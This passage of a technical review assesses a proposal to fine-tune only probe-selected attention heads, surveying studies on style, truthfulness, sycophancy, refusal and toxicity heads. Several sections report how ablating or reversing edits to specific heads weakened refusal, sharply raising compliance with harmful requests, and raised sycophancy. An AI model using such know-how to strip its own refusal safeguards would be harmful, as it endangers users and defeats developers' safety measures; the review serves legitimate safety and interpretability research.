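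Other researchers have trained LoRA on selected heads, mostly in models that process images. *Selective LoRA for Visual Tokens and Attention Heads* (Luo, Logeswaran and colleagues, 2025) shares one A across each layer and gives every chosen head its own B. It divides the update by the square root of the number of heads chosen in the layer, so that layers with many chosen heads don't change more than the rest. It selects heads without a probe, by attaching a tiny adapter to every head, computing the gradient of the task's error, and ranking heads by the size of the gradient on each B. This measures how much training a head could reduce the error, which is more relevant to where PG-PEFT should adapt the model than whether a probe can read style from that head. On tasks such as locating objects in images, the restricted adapter matched or came close to standard LoRA.

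*Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA* (Sandhu, Senapati and Kammachi, 2026) comes closest to testing the selection itself. LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model from 2023, often describes objects that are not in the picture. Sandhu and colleagues ranked its heads by how far their attention to the image dropped around the invented objects. They then ablated heads one at a time, selected the 32 whose removal most affected the probability of the invented words, and used gradient masking to train only those heads' query, key and value slices. Because LLaVA's heads don't share keys and values, this left the other heads' slices unchanged. The share of captions with an invented object fell from 37 to 26.5 per cent.

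They also trained the same number of randomly chosen heads in each layer. On 200 separate images, 40 per cent of the random-head model's captions contained an invented object, compared with 10 per cent for the selected heads. The random-head model did no better than the untrained model. This is good evidence that the choice of heads mattered, but the size of the benefit is uncertain for two reasons. In the main test, training the selected heads shortened captions from 61 words to 28, and shorter captions leave less room for invented objects. The selected heads' rates on the two sets of images, 10 and 26.5 per cent, also differ by more than chance would explain, although the untrained model did about equally well on both sets.

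Training only attention heads may also limit how much the model learns. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* compared adapters on different parts of Llama-3.1-8B and found that LoRA on the attention matrices alone clearly underperformed LoRA on the MLPs alone, even with about the same number of trainable parameters. PG-PEFT with a few dozen heads might look safer than standard LoRA because it has learned less about persuasion. Luo and colleagues' result doesn't settle whether training only heads limits learning, because they treat standard LoRA as an adapter on the attention matrices.

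### Scaling the update or blocking it

Targeted scaling differs from selective application in kind, not just in degree, because a smaller alpha doesn't restrict which updates training can produce. If alpha is halved, training can still produce the same update, (alpha/r)BA, by doubling B, and nothing in the method prevents this.

Suppose raising one weight by 0.05 improves performance on a task, the adapter has rank 1, and A stays at 0.1. Adam, the usual training algorithm, moves B by roughly the learning rate, here 0.01, at each step.

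| alpha/r | B needed for the change | Steps needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 100 |

Lowering alpha has slowed the change without limiting it. Hu and colleagues observed that tuning alpha under Adam is roughly the same as tuning the learning rate. According to Thinking Machines, halving alpha and doubling B's learning rate leaves training under Adam exactly the same. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Primacy of Magnitude in Low-Rank Adaptation*, prove a similar equivalence that also covers plain gradient descent, where B's learning rate has to rise fourfold instead. Learning rate and alpha, the two settings Tiwari names for adjusting strength, therefore have largely the same effect.

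A lower alpha can still change the result, because the other heads may learn enough to satisfy the objective while the dampened heads are learning slowly. Training then no longer pushes the dampened heads to change. But if the task can be learned only through a dampened head, longer training will eventually change that head.

Setting a separate strength for each head takes some extra programming. The documentation for Hugging Face's PEFT library, widely used software for LoRA, describes an option that sets alpha for each named layer or matrix, but not for slices within one. For the query matrix, a researcher could train

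W + (1/r)DBA

where D is a diagonal matrix (zero everywhere except on its diagonal) that holds each head's chosen strength, repeated 128 times. For the output matrix, D goes on the other side: W + (1/r)BAD. Selective application is then the case in which some strengths are zero. Training can compensate for any strength above zero, however small, but not for zero itself. With D in place, the random columns of A do no harm either, because D removes them.

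A hard limit between these extremes requires a different kind of adapter. *DeLoRA* (Bini, Girrbach and Akata, 2025) divides each of the r pieces of BA by its own size, then multiplies the result by a strength λ and the size of the original matrix. However large A and B become, the update cannot exceed λ times the size of that matrix. DeLoRA normally trains λ as well, so a hard limit requires fixing it, and limiting individual heads would require a separate adapter for each head's slice of the matrix. Even then, the limit applies only to the size of the weight change, and a small change in the wrong direction might still do a lot of damage.

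The strategies also differ in how they treat components that score low on both properties. Scaling presumably trains these at normal strength, while selective application leaves them frozen because it applies LoRA only to the adaptation-critical components. Under selective application, the safety probes therefore affect only components that appear on both the adaptation and safety lists.

If the style and toxicity rankings of the 1,024 heads were unrelated, the top 100 for style and the top 100 for toxicity would share about ten heads (100 × 100 / 1,024). Using the safety map to exclude the shared heads would then mean training about 90 heads instead of 100. Any large gain in safety would come mainly from training so few heads, which a researcher could check by training all 100. The safety map would matter much more if the rule were to train everything except the safety-critical components.

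### Two meanings of "safety-critical"

In the first stage, Tiwari looks for components linked to "safety violations", such as toxicity and bias. The abstract also describes a safety violation as "a failure of guardrails", and in the second stage Tiwari freezes "safety-critical" components. These phrases could refer to two quite different sets: toxicity-linked components, whose activation predicts toxic or biased output, and refusal-critical components, which the model needs to refuse harmful requests.

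| | Toxicity-linked | Refusal-critical |
|---|---|---|
| How to find it | Probe for toxic or biased output | Remove it and see whether the model starts to comply |
| Effect of freezing it | Keeps whatever toxicity its weights already contribute | Meant to protect refusal |
| Effect of training it | May reduce or increase toxicity, depending on the data | May weaken refusal |

Freezing makes sense for refusal-critical components, and later experiments test how well it protects refusal. But freezing toxicity-linked components conflicts with the proposal's combined objective, which includes reducing toxicity, because it prevents training from changing the components most closely associated with toxicity. At best, it stops their weights from getting worse. To make a model less toxic, there is more reason to retrain these components on suitable data, as other researchers have done. Scaling down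 their updates has the same problem, since it also slows any improvement.

Probes alone may not distinguish a head that helps write insults from one that detects an insult in the user's message and helps the model decline to join in. Both heads could get the same probe score, and retraining the second to respond less to toxicity could damage refusal. Labelling only the model's output, not the prompt, would reduce the confusion but not remove it, because toxic prompts make toxic output more likely. A surer test is to ablate the head and measure both the toxicity of ordinary answers and how often the model refuses harmful requests.

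### Heads that score high on both style and toxicity

The style and toxicity lists are likely to overlap more than they would by chance. Assertive language is closer to rudeness than empathetic language is, so a probe trained on assertive and empathetic personas may partly detect hostility. A toxicity probe may likewise detect bluntness.

A researcher can check for this by writing examples in all four combinations: assertive and civil, assertive and toxic, empathetic and civil, and empathetic and toxic. The last might be a condescending or bigoted remark in a kindly tone. The researcher then fits the style probe on civil examples only, and the toxicity probe on examples in a single style. If a head's score for one property falls to near chance, the head was on that property's list because style and toxicity were confounded, and the researcher can remove it.

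Heads that still score high on both need a causal test. Ablating each one shows whether its removal affects style, toxicity, refusal or some mixture of these. Ablation was also how Sandhu and colleagues screened their shortlist, although they were looking for a single property. A reasonable set of rules would be:

- If the model refuses less without the head, freeze it, whatever its style score.
- If only style changes, train it.
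- If only toxicity changes, leave it out of the style training and consider retraining it separately to reduce toxicity.
- If style and toxicity both change, train the model once with the head and once without it, and compare toxicity at equal success on the task.
- If nothing changes, leave it frozen, since there is little evidence that training it would help.

Ablation shows what a head does now, which may differ from what training it would do. Sun and colleagues point out that a component can look important because it gathers and amplifies signals from earlier layers, while the weights that produce the behaviour are elsewhere. Their method compares a base model with a fine-tuned version. It copies one component's weights from the fine-tuned model into the base model and calculates how much of the difference between the two this restores:

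share restored = (base with copied weights − base) / (fine-tuned − base)

Each term is a score for the behaviour on the same inputs. Sun and colleagues measured an internal signal for following instructions and found that it probably originated in early layers, and that heads in the middle layers collected it and passed it on.

The same calculation could settle some of the doubtful cases in PG-PEFT. A researcher would train standard LoRA once, copy the trained query and output slices of each doubtful head into the original model, one head at a time, and score each result for style, toxicity and refusal. A head whose new weights produce the persona without the toxicity is a good candidate for training. If the weights produce both, choosing between heads won't separate them, and the researcher would have to change the training data or restrict the direction of the update within the head. Copying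 one head at a time can miss effects that depend on several heads, so the final selection still has to be tested in a full training run.

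## Finding the attention heads that carry style and persona

PG-PEFT can work as Tiwari intends only if the heads that carry style are mostly different from the heads that safety depends on. The closest evidence comes from researchers who found heads linked to a style or persona and then edited those heads' activations while the model was running. These methods don't fine-tune the model, so they don't show what training the same heads would do.

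### Editing style in 64 heads

Ma and colleagues' method, DRESS, makes a chat model answer in the style of Shakespeare's plays or *Dream of the Red Chamber*, an eighteenth-century Chinese novel. The training set for each style has about 4,000 questions, all paired with a stylised answer and a plain one. About half of the Shakespeare questions and nearly two thirds of the Chinese ones come from dialogue in the works or their adaptations. The rest are ordinary chatbot questions, for which GPT-4 rewrote plain answers in the target style.

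Ma and colleagues ranked the 1,600 attention heads in Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat, a model from early 2024, by probe accuracy and kept the top 64. Every layer had some heads that were sensitive to style.

DRESS then narrows the edit further. For each pair of answers, it subtracts a head's activation on the plain answer from its activation on the stylised one. Since the two answers mean the same thing, the difference should mostly reflect style. A standard technique called singular value decomposition finds the 16 directions, out of a possible 128, that account for most of these differences. Together they form the head's style subspace, and DRESS changes the activation only along them:

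new activation = old activation + α₁v₁ + … + α₁₆v₁₆

αᵢ = λ(1 + γᵢ)βᵢ

Here vᵢ is one of the 16 directions, βᵢ is the average difference between stylised and plain activations along it, and λ is an overall strength, which Ma and colleagues set to 3. The remaining term, γᵢ, lies between −1 and 1 and changes with every token. It is high when the current activation still has to move along vᵢ to reach the average stylised activation, and low when it has overshot. If βᵢ is 0.2, for example, the edit is 0.9 when γᵢ is 0.5 and 0.3 when γᵢ is −0.5. (This assumes that vᵢ points towards the target style, so that βᵢ is positive.)

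Ma and colleagues compared DRESS with a prompt containing three examples, with ordinary LoRA at rank 8 on the attention matrices, and with Li and colleagues' inference-time intervention. In the table, style is the percentage of answers that a separate classifier assigned to the target style. Meaning is how similar the answer is to the unedited model's, measured with an embedding model, which maps similar texts to nearby vectors. Fluency is 1/(1 + log perplexity), as a percentage.

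| Method | Shakespeare: style | Meaning | Fluency | *Red Chamber*: style | Meaning | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 98.0 | 69.9 | 37.8 | 93.0 | 66.2 | 36.8 |
| LoRA | 95.5 | 69.8 | 36.8 | 85.3 | 69.0 | 40.0 |
| Inference-time intervention | 99.5 | 70.5 | 36.3 | 84.7 | 70.3 | 36.7 |
| DRESS | 99.5 | 73.3 | 39.6 | 97.0 | 70.8 | 42.4 |

DRESS leads or ties in every column, but this is only weak evidence that its choice of heads matters. Inference-time intervention also edited 64 heads, so DRESS's advantage over it must come mainly from how DRESS edits them. Much of that advantage comes from γᵢ. Without that term, style on the Chinese set fell from 97.0 to 89.0 and fluency from 42.4 to 37.8. Ma and colleagues didn't try 64 random heads, and DRESS performed about equally well when they edited more heads, so the exact selection may not matter much.

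The meaning score can also miss factual errors. If an answer got a fact wrong but stayed close to the original in topic and wording, its similarity score would barely change.

### What style edits do to truthfulness

*Balancing Stylization and Truth via Disentangled Representation Steering* (Shen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that such errors were common. When asked which birds can add as well as humans, a model edited with DRESS replied in mock-Elizabethan English that birds living in colleges might learn arithmetic.

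Shen and colleagues used the same model and style data, and trained two probes on every head. One distinguished stylised from plain answers, and the other true from false answers to TruthfulQA questions. They took the same number of top heads from each ranking. The two lists overlapped, but they don't report how long the lists were or how many heads appeared in both. If each had 64 heads, as in DRESS, chance would produce two or three shared heads (64 × 64 / 1,600). The rankings differed by depth, with style readable throughout the network and truthfulness most readable in the middle layers.

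Shen and colleagues also measured the angle between the average style difference and the average truthfulness difference within each head. The two were more closely aligned, or more closely opposed, in the shared heads than in the others. Moving a shared head towards Shakespearean style therefore tends to move it along the truthfulness direction too. The evidence for this is weaker than the reported p-value of 0.0011 suggests, because the reported test statistic (t = 2.71) is too small to give that value.

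They found that style and truthfulness directions taken from different heads were almost perpendicular, and concluded that separate heads don't interfere with each other. This doesn't follow, because each head has its own coordinate system. The fifth number in one head's activation doesn't correspond to the fifth number in another's. Comparing directions from two heads requires first multiplying each direction by its head's output matrix, which maps it into the residual stream. The two heads could still write in the same direction there.

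Their method, StyliTruth, steers towards the style and towards truthfulness at the same time. Heads on only one list get only that edit. In shared heads, the method first removes the style subspace from the truthfulness differences, a step called orthogonal deflation:

new truthfulness differences = old truthfulness differences × (I − VVᵀ)

where the columns of V are the style directions and I is the identity matrix. A second singular value decomposition then finds the main truthfulness directions in what is left. In two dimensions, if style is (1, 0) and truthfulness is (0.6, 0.8), the method keeps (0, 0.8) for truthfulness. A style edit no longer moves the activation along that direction.

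The method discards any truthfulness information that lies along the style directions, which in this example is 36 per cent of the squared length. Shen and colleagues argue that the loss is negligible in practice, at about K/d, where K is the number of style directions and d is the number of dimensions. With 16 directions in a 128-dimensional head, the loss would be an eighth. The estimate also assumes that style and truthfulness are unrelated, but the method exists because they are related in these heads.

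The table shows the percentage of answers in the target style and the percentage that were both truthful and informative.

| Method | Shakespeare: style | Truthful and informative | *Red Chamber*: style | Truthful and informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference-time intervention | 98.8 | 19.4 | 97.5 | 9.7 |
| DRESS | 97.5 | 33.3 | 98.8 | 30.6 |
| StyliTruth | 97.5 | 38.9 | 91.3 | 50.0 |

The table has no score for the unedited model, so it doesn't show how much the style edits reduced truthfulness. The best hint of that missing score comes from a weak steering method that put only 7.5 per cent of the Chinese answers into the target style. Of its answers, 59.7 per cent were truthful and informative.

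The test was also small. Every truthfulness score in the comparison is a multiple of 1/72, which suggests there were 72 questions. If so, StyliTruth beat DRESS by four answers for Shakespeare, which could easily be luck, and by 14 for the Chinese style, which is harder to attribute to luck.

DRESS does not try to steer towards truthfulness, so a fairer comparison for StyliTruth is the same method without the separation step. On the Chinese style, that version scored 31.9 per cent, almost the same as DRESS. Steering towards truthfulness achieved almost nothing until the method separated the style directions from the truthfulness directions. This suggests that a map of heads is too coarse for the heads that style and truthfulness share, where the direction of the change matters.

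### How much overlap to expect

*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) offers a better way to measure overlap, though it studies two safety-related properties rather than style. Pandey ranked the heads in each of twelve open models by how much their contribution to the residual stream changed between true and false statements, then by how much it changed between users with correct and incorrect opinions. The second ranking is meant to find the heads involved in sycophancy. From the top of each ranking, Pandey kept about the square root of the model's total number of heads, so the two lists would share about one head by chance. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two lists of 32 shared 21 heads. Across the twelve models, the shared fraction ranged from 40 to 87 per cent, with a median of 67.

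Rankings for sentiment and topic, which have nothing to do with correctness, still overlapped four to seven times more than chance would predict, so some heads evidently rank highly for many properties. To show that style and truthfulness have a special connection, their overlap would therefore have to exceed the overlap between style and some unrelated property, not just chance.

Overlap also depends on how one ranks the heads. Genadi and colleagues ranked them by probe accuracy and found that about ten of the top 32 sycophancy heads in Gemma-3-4B (32 per cent) were also among the top 32 for truthfulness. With 272 heads in the model, chance would give about four. The probes' directions for the two properties were slightly opposed, with an average cosine of −0.22. Steering along the truthfulness direction made answers more accurate but did little to stop the model from giving way when a user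 objected.

Changing shared heads doesn't necessarily damage both properties, even when the overlap is large. When Pandey zeroed the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B, sycophancy rose from 28 to 81 per cent, but accuracy in judging facts barely changed, from 69 to 70 per cent. The model also used many of the same heads when agreeing with opinions that have no right answer, but those heads wrote this agreement in a nearly perpendicular direction.

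Overlap with the heads that support refusal would be a more direct concern for PG-PEFT. In *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025) looked for heads in Llama-3-8B-Instruct that support both false answers and refusal. They disabled heads one at a time and measured how each removal changed the probability of a false answer relative to a true one, and of a harmful answer relative to a refusal. They report a "notable overlap" between the two sets of heads. Disabling 20 of the shared heads made the model comply with more harmful requests.

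They also trained a rank-1 LoRA to give false answers and applied it in reverse, which made the model more truthful. At the strongest setting, the TruthfulQA score rose from 14.4 to 26.1 per cent, but the success rate of harmful requests from AdvBench rose from 0.8 to 74.8 per cent. At a weaker setting, the TruthfulQA score was 15.6 per cent and the AdvBench success rate was 2.2 per cent. The result shows that a change meant to improve one desirable property can remove another. It doesn't prove that shared heads were the cause, because a large enough push in many directions might break refusal.

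### Three heads for six personas

*Steering at the Source* (Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence against separate heads for style and safety. It studies six personas in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Three are styles (humorous, passionate, and a defeatist persona called "loser"), and three are safety problems (evil, sycophantic, and prone to making things up).

They computed a vector for each persona without a trained probe. They averaged the model's activations over answers written under a system prompt that asked for the persona, then subtracted the average under a neutral prompt. The vector changed direction abruptly at one attention layer and then stayed nearly constant. Within that layer, they scored each head by how much it contributed to the layer's total persona vector. Heads 3, 5 and 28 of layer 20 in Qwen, and heads 24, 30 and 32 of layer 14 in Llama,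 were the top three for all six personas.

Steering these heads under a neutral prompt produced the personas. In Qwen, zeroing them and other high-scoring heads in nearby layers sharply weakened prompted personas, while zeroing random heads did not. Scores for general knowledge and coherence stayed stable. Izawa and colleagues also compared five places to steer, measuring how strongly steering at each could express or suppress a persona while keeping the text coherent. The selected heads gave the best result in 11 of 12 cases for Qwen and 9 of 12 for Llama. All three exceptions in Llama involved strengthening a harmful persona.

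If humour and malice pass through the same three heads, selective application has no good option, because training those heads could change both and freezing them would remove the most obvious place to learn a persona. But the wording of the prompts might explain the overlap more simply. Every persona prompt began by telling the model that it was a certain kind of assistant, such as an evil or a humorous one, and every neutral prompt called it a helpful one. The three heads may implement whatever character the prompt specifies. A model that learns its style from example conversations could rely on different heads.

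The concentration in one layer may also be specific to smaller models. Izawa and colleagues found such heads in several layers of Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. DRESS's probes also detected style in every layer, although that shows only where style is readable.

### Repairing a model by copying 17 heads

In an informal experiment posted on an online forum in 2026, copying the outputs of 17 attention heads from the original Qwen2.5-7B largely repaired a version fine-tuned with a LoRA adapter to give bad medical advice. The experimenter used activation patching to copy the outputs of selected components into the fine-tuned model as both models processed the same questions.

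The search covered 784 heads and 224 blocks of MLP neurons. It started with the 200 components that the adapter had changed most and tested each one on multiple-choice medical questions. It then built a set by adding the best components one at a time, provided that scores on unrelated science questions held up. The final set contained 17 heads in layers 12 to 19 and no MLP neuron blocks.

A language model then rated written answers to 36 new medical questions, without knowing which method had produced them.

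| Model | Safe | Borderline | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 30 | 5 | 1 |
| Fine-tuned on bad advice | 3 | 4 | 29 |
| Fine-tuned, 17 heads copied from the original | 27 | 8 | 1 |
| Fine-tuned, three safe examples in the prompt | 23 | 4 | 9 |
| Fine-tuned, one "bad advice" direction removed | 10 | 8 | 18 |

The improvement from 3 to 27 safe answers is far too large to be chance, even with 36 questions. It is less clear whether these particular heads were needed. On the multiple-choice questions, 17 random components helped much less, but the experimenter didn't include them in the test of written answers. After the experimenter loosened one setting, a similar search on Llama-3.1-8B raised safe answers from 3 to 19 out of 30, compared with 24 for the original model. Each model came from a single training run, and no doctor checked the advice.

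The result also suggests that freezing heads found this way may be ineffective. If the adapter changed only MLP weights, as the post reports, the 17 heads had the same weights in both models, and freezing them during fine-tuning would have prevented nothing. This is hard to reconcile with the first step of the search, because if the adapter didn't change the heads, none of them should have been among its 200 most changed components. The post also reports almost no relation between how much the adapter changed a component and how much copying that component helped.

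A second experiment in the same post tested whether probes find the layers that matter for personality. In a chat model with 28 layers, probes detected sycophancy best at layer 21, and agreeableness and risk-seeking best at layer 20. The experimenter then damaged parts of the network and subtracted the loss on unrelated questions from the loss of each trait. For sycophancy, most of the parts that mattered were attention layers between 12 and 16, so the post puts the gap between these layers and the probe's best layer at about six layers. The most important single part, an MLP at layer 18, was closer to the probe's best layer. For the other two traits, no layer mattered more than it did for the unrelated questions. Someone who used the probes to decide which layers to train or freeze would have picked layers 20 and 21 and missed most of the parts that mattered for sycophancy.

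The experimenter also disabled 17 components chosen to weaken sycophancy, agreeableness and conscientiousness together. On a questionnaire of about 150 two-choice questions, the share of answers classed as psychopathic rose from 9 to 35 per cent. This was one run on one model, but it suggests that making a model less agreeable, for example to train a firm negotiator, might bring out traits that nobody was trying to change.

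## Finding and retraining the parts behind toxicity and gender bias

Tiwari's proposal would freeze the components that predict toxic output, or train them only weakly. *CausalDetox* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead looks for the attention heads behind toxic text, then steers or retrains them. It also replaces probe accuracy with a score meant to identify heads that cause toxicity, so its experiments test both whether the choice of heads matters and whether probes are a good way to choose them.

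Their score needs pairs of sentences that have the same meaning but differ in toxicity. They took about 6,500 sentences from ToxiGen and 14,200 from Implicit Hate, a collection of veiled hate speech. They then had Vicuna-13B, an open chat model from 2023, write a toxic and a non-toxic paraphrase of each sentence. They used Vicuna because two Llama models often refused to write the toxic version, but Vicuna still produced no usable toxic paraphrase for 12 per cent of the ToxiGen sentences. A third dataset, ParaDetox, pairs toxic sentences with non-toxic rewrites by people.

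The instruction for the non-toxic version asked Vicuna to be polite as well as non-toxic, so a head that detects politeness rather than toxicity could still score well.

### Necessary and sufficient heads

The idea behind the score comes from *Desiderata for Representation Learning* (Wang and Jordan, 2021), which is about telling useful features of data from accidental ones. Its example is a program that labels photographs of dogs. A dog's face is sufficient for the label. Grass often appears in such photographs, but it isn't sufficient, because adding grass to a picture doesn't put a dog in it. Once the program has found the face, the four legs add nothing, so including them in a description of the picture is unnecessary.

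For toxicity, suppose that a head's activation is a simple feature that is either on or off. Three probabilities describe its relation to toxic text:

- Probability of necessity (PN): among toxic cases with the feature on, the share that would not have been toxic with it off.
- Probability of sufficiency (PS): among non-toxic cases with the feature off, the share that would have been toxic with it on.
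- Probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS): among all cases, the share that would be toxic with the feature on and non-toxic with it off.

In symbols, with Y(on) and Y(off) for the outcome under each setting:

PNS = P(Y(on) = toxic and Y(off) = non-toxic)

*Seeking the Sufficiency and Necessity Causal Features in Multimodal Representation Learning* (2024) writes the same quantity as a weighted sum of the other two:

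PNS = PN × P(on, toxic) + PS × P(off, non-toxic)

Nobody can observe the same case with the feature both on and off, but under some assumptions one can calculate PNS from ordinary data. Suppose that out of 100 cases, 50 are toxic only when the feature is on, 20 are toxic either way, and 30 are never toxic. Then 70 per cent are toxic with the feature on and 20 per cent with it off. The difference, 50 percentage points, is the PNS. *Invariant Learning via Probability of Sufficient and Necessary Causes* (2023) uses this difference as its formula.

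The calculation assumes that nothing else influences both the feature and toxicity, and that turning the feature on never makes a case less toxic. If the second assumption fails, the cases that become less toxic cancel out some that become more toxic, and the difference is only a lower bound on PNS.

### What the score measures

A real activation is a list of 128 numbers, so Wang and colleagues need a version of this bound that works for continuous values. For each head, they fit a linear regression that predicts a sentence's toxicity label (0 or 1) from the head's activation z and a list of control variables c. The score adds up one term per sentence:

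score = (1/2σ²) × sum of (s² + 2sg)

s = β·(z − average z)

g = γ·(c − average c)

β and γ are the weights that the regression learns, and σ² is the variance of its errors. For each sentence, s is how far the head's activation moves the predicted toxicity away from the average, and g is how far the controls move it. Wang and colleagues rank all the heads by this score and keep the top K.

The controls come from a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses the activations of all the heads into 32 numbers and is trained to reconstruct the activations from them. These numbers are meant to capture whatever affects many heads at once, such as topic and style. If a head predicts toxicity only because it responds to a topic that often attracts abuse, and the controls capture that topic, the head should get little credit.

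Since s² + 2sg equals (s + g)² − g², the score measures how much the head adds to the variation in predicted toxicity beyond what the controls supply, relative to the regression's errors. It is still a measure of prediction, similar to a linear probe with control variables, and calculating it requires no intervention on the model. The score is usually positive and the logarithm of a probability never is, so the paper's description of it as a log probability can't be literally correct, though only the ranking of the heads matters.

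The causal interpretation depends on assumptions that fit photographs better than language models. In Wang and Jordan's example, people label each picture by looking at it, so the picture determines the label. With a language model, the text the model is reading determines both the label and the activation, so changing the activation would not change the label. A developer, however, needs to know whether changing the activation would change the text the model writes next.

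The 32 controls may also miss some shared influences, or absorb part of the toxicity signal if many heads carry it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not established full causal identification, and they rely on experiments with the selected heads for support.

### Steering and removing the selected heads

They compared the attention heads they had selected with heads chosen by probe accuracy, using the steering method from Li and colleagues' *Inference-Time Intervention*. Each model continued sentences from the datasets, and Detoxify, an automated classifier, rated the continuations for toxicity from 0 to 1. The table shows results for LLaMA-3-8B, a 2024 model, on the ToxiGen pairs, with 36 of its 1,024 heads steered. The first test used the same steering vectors for every prompt, while the second used vectors derived mainly from the 256 training examples most similar to each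 prompt.

| Heads steered | Same vectors: toxicity | Perplexity | Vectors for each prompt: toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.250 | 13.0 | 0.250 | 13.0 |
| Random | Not tested | Not tested | 0.245 | 14.9 |
| Highest probe accuracy | 0.208 | 19.4 | 0.204 | 14.2 |
| Highest PNS score | 0.183 | 13.0 | 0.173 | 14.8 |

The second test included random heads as a matched control, which many of the steering studies lack. Steering random heads achieved almost no reduction, while steering probe-selected heads achieved about 60 per cent of the reduction from steering PNS-selected heads. Probe accuracy was therefore a useful guide to where to steer, but a worse one than PNS. The large rise in perplexity for probe-selected heads appeared only in the first test, so it may depend on the steering vectors as much as on the heads.

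PNS-selected heads have a small but consistent advantage over probe-selected heads. Wang and colleagues tested four models from 2023 and 2024 on three datasets, and PNS-selected heads gave lower toxicity in all 12 cases. Their published searches for the best number of heads and steering strength cover only their own method, which may have given it an advantage. Two of the authors also rated 60 outputs per method in a blind test. Toxicity was 0.240 for the untouched model, 0.203 with probe-selected heads and 0.184 with PNS-selected heads. The gap between the last two is about one output in 60.

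The result of a companion control is hard to explain. Wang and colleagues shuffled which non-toxic sentence was paired with which toxic one before averaging the differences between their activations. Toxicity returned to 0.248, and they concluded that correct pairing was essential. But the formula they give for this control is a plain average, which shuffling can't change: (a − c) + (b − d) equals (b − c) + (a − d). Something other than the pairing must have differed between the two runs. The random-head comparison would be worth repeating because it used the same set-up.

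They also ablated heads without steering. Removing the top 36 heads by PNS lowered toxicity from 0.250 to 0.209 and raised perplexity from 13.0 to 16.1. Removing the top 36 by probe accuracy lowered toxicity only to 0.239 and raised perplexity to 30.5, and removing just the top 12 by probe accuracy made the model slightly more toxic. This agrees with Yan and Yao's finding that probe accuracy is a poor indicator of a head's causal effect, although a comparison with randomly chosen heads would have been useful here too.

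Steering weakened other abilities. With 36 heads steered, LLaMA-3-8B's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 51.4 to 46.7 per cent. Wang and colleagues don't report the same test for probe-selected heads, so it isn't clear which way of selecting heads does less damage to other abilities at the same level of toxicity.

### Fine-tuning 18 and 36 heads

For a permanent change, Wang and colleagues trained the selected heads' projection weights for five epochs. The training objective is unusual:

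maximise: sum of the selected heads' PNS scores − λ × (change in the model's output)

The last term is a KL divergence, which measures how much the model's next-token probabilities have changed, and λ is its weight. The objective makes the selected heads better at distinguishing toxic from non-toxic sentences, which is the reverse of training a model to lower its score on a toxicity probe. No term rewards less toxic text. Wang and colleagues describe the result as unlearning, but their plot of one head's activations shows toxic and non-toxic sentences further apart after training.

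Toxicity nevertheless fell a little. The untouched model's score was 0.250.

| Heads selected | Steering only | Fine-tuning only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 0.238 | 0.220 | 0.201 |
| 36 | 0.183 | 0.231 | 0.169 |

Fine-tuning alone lowered toxicity by 0.030 with 18 heads and by 0.019 with 36. Both changes are smaller than the reported spread in the untouched model's score, 0.034. The comparison might still be reliable if the tuned and untouched models did better or worse on the same prompts, but we can't check this without a reported spread for the tuned models. Training twice as many heads also reduced toxicity less, which would be odd if the method worked by removing toxicity from the heads responsible.

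Wang and colleagues' conclusion that fine-tuning captures most of the possible gain holds for 18 heads but not for 36. Fine-tuning accounts for about 61 per cent of the combined reduction with 18 heads but only 24 per cent with 36, where steering alone works much better. Fine-tuning on ToxiGen also gave mixed results on the other datasets. When both models were steered, the tuned model was less toxic than the original in three of the four settings tested and more toxic in the fourth.

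The training may also have changed heads that weren't selected. The PNS score depends on a head's activation before the output matrix, so training must work mainly through the query, key and value weights. Heads in this model share keys and values, so changing those weights for a selected head also changes unselected heads. Wang and colleagues don't specify whether they avoided this by training only the query weights.

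Their appendices include a comparison with random heads only for steering. They don't report results for fine-tuning random or probe-selected heads, or for ordinary LoRA. The study therefore doesn't show that choosing the heads improved the fine-tuning, even if the fall in toxicity is real. Wang and colleagues suggest restricting LoRA to the selected heads as future work, so the version closest to Tiwari's proposal remains untested for toxicity.

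### Why head selection may get harder in larger models

The steering results in *CausalDetox* come mostly from models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. On the larger Vicuna-13B, steering barely changed toxicity, which started at 0.213 and ended between 0.204 and 0.215 across four settings.

In *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026) tested a much larger model, LLaMA-3.3-70B. They located toxicity with a lens, a small module trained to turn an activation into a prediction of the next word. Unlike a probe, a lens needs no labelled examples. They ran 200 toxic prompts through each model, took the 50 words the lens ranked highest for each head, and counted how many were on a list of toxic words.

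The five highest-scoring heads produced 35 per cent of all the toxic words counted in the 8B model and about 10 per cent in the 70B model. Pettyjohn and colleagues then set the top 15 heads in each model to zero.

| Change in toxicity | LLaMA-3-8B | LLaMA-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| 15 highest-scoring heads removed | −16.7% | −4.1% |
| 15 random heads removed | +4.2% | −0.5% |

They conclude that removing heads works only when the toxicity signal is concentrated enough, and that at 70B, removing the selected heads worked no better than removing random ones. The 70B test used 40 prompts and a single run, so it can't distinguish a small benefit from none.

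The comparison also removes the same number of heads from both models, even though the larger model has more. LLaMA-3.3-70B has 5,120 heads, so removing 15 affects 0.3 per cent of them, compared with 1.5 per cent in the 8B model. Matching that proportion would mean removing 75. The top five heads were slightly more dominant at 70B, with about 100 times the share they would have under an even spread, compared with about 70 times at 8B. Removing more heads from the larger model might therefore still work.

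The positive result at 8B is also fragile. Pettyjohn and colleagues repeated the removal with heads chosen by three other lenses, all of which identified the same strongest head. Toxicity fell by 7.3 per cent with one lens and barely changed with the other two, so the benefit evidently depended on which other heads were removed.

Attention heads may not be the best place to intervene. Pettyjohn and colleagues subtracted a toxic direction from different parts of the 8B model. Doing this at the MLP outputs lowered toxicity by 34 per cent, about three times as much as doing it at the selected heads. Yet MLP outputs showed the weakest toxicity signal of the six kinds of activation they examined. The inputs to the MLPs showed a strong signal, but changing those made the text more toxic. Tiwari's proposal allows for probing MLP layers, but ranking by signal strength would have put MLP outputs last,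 even though they were the most effective target.

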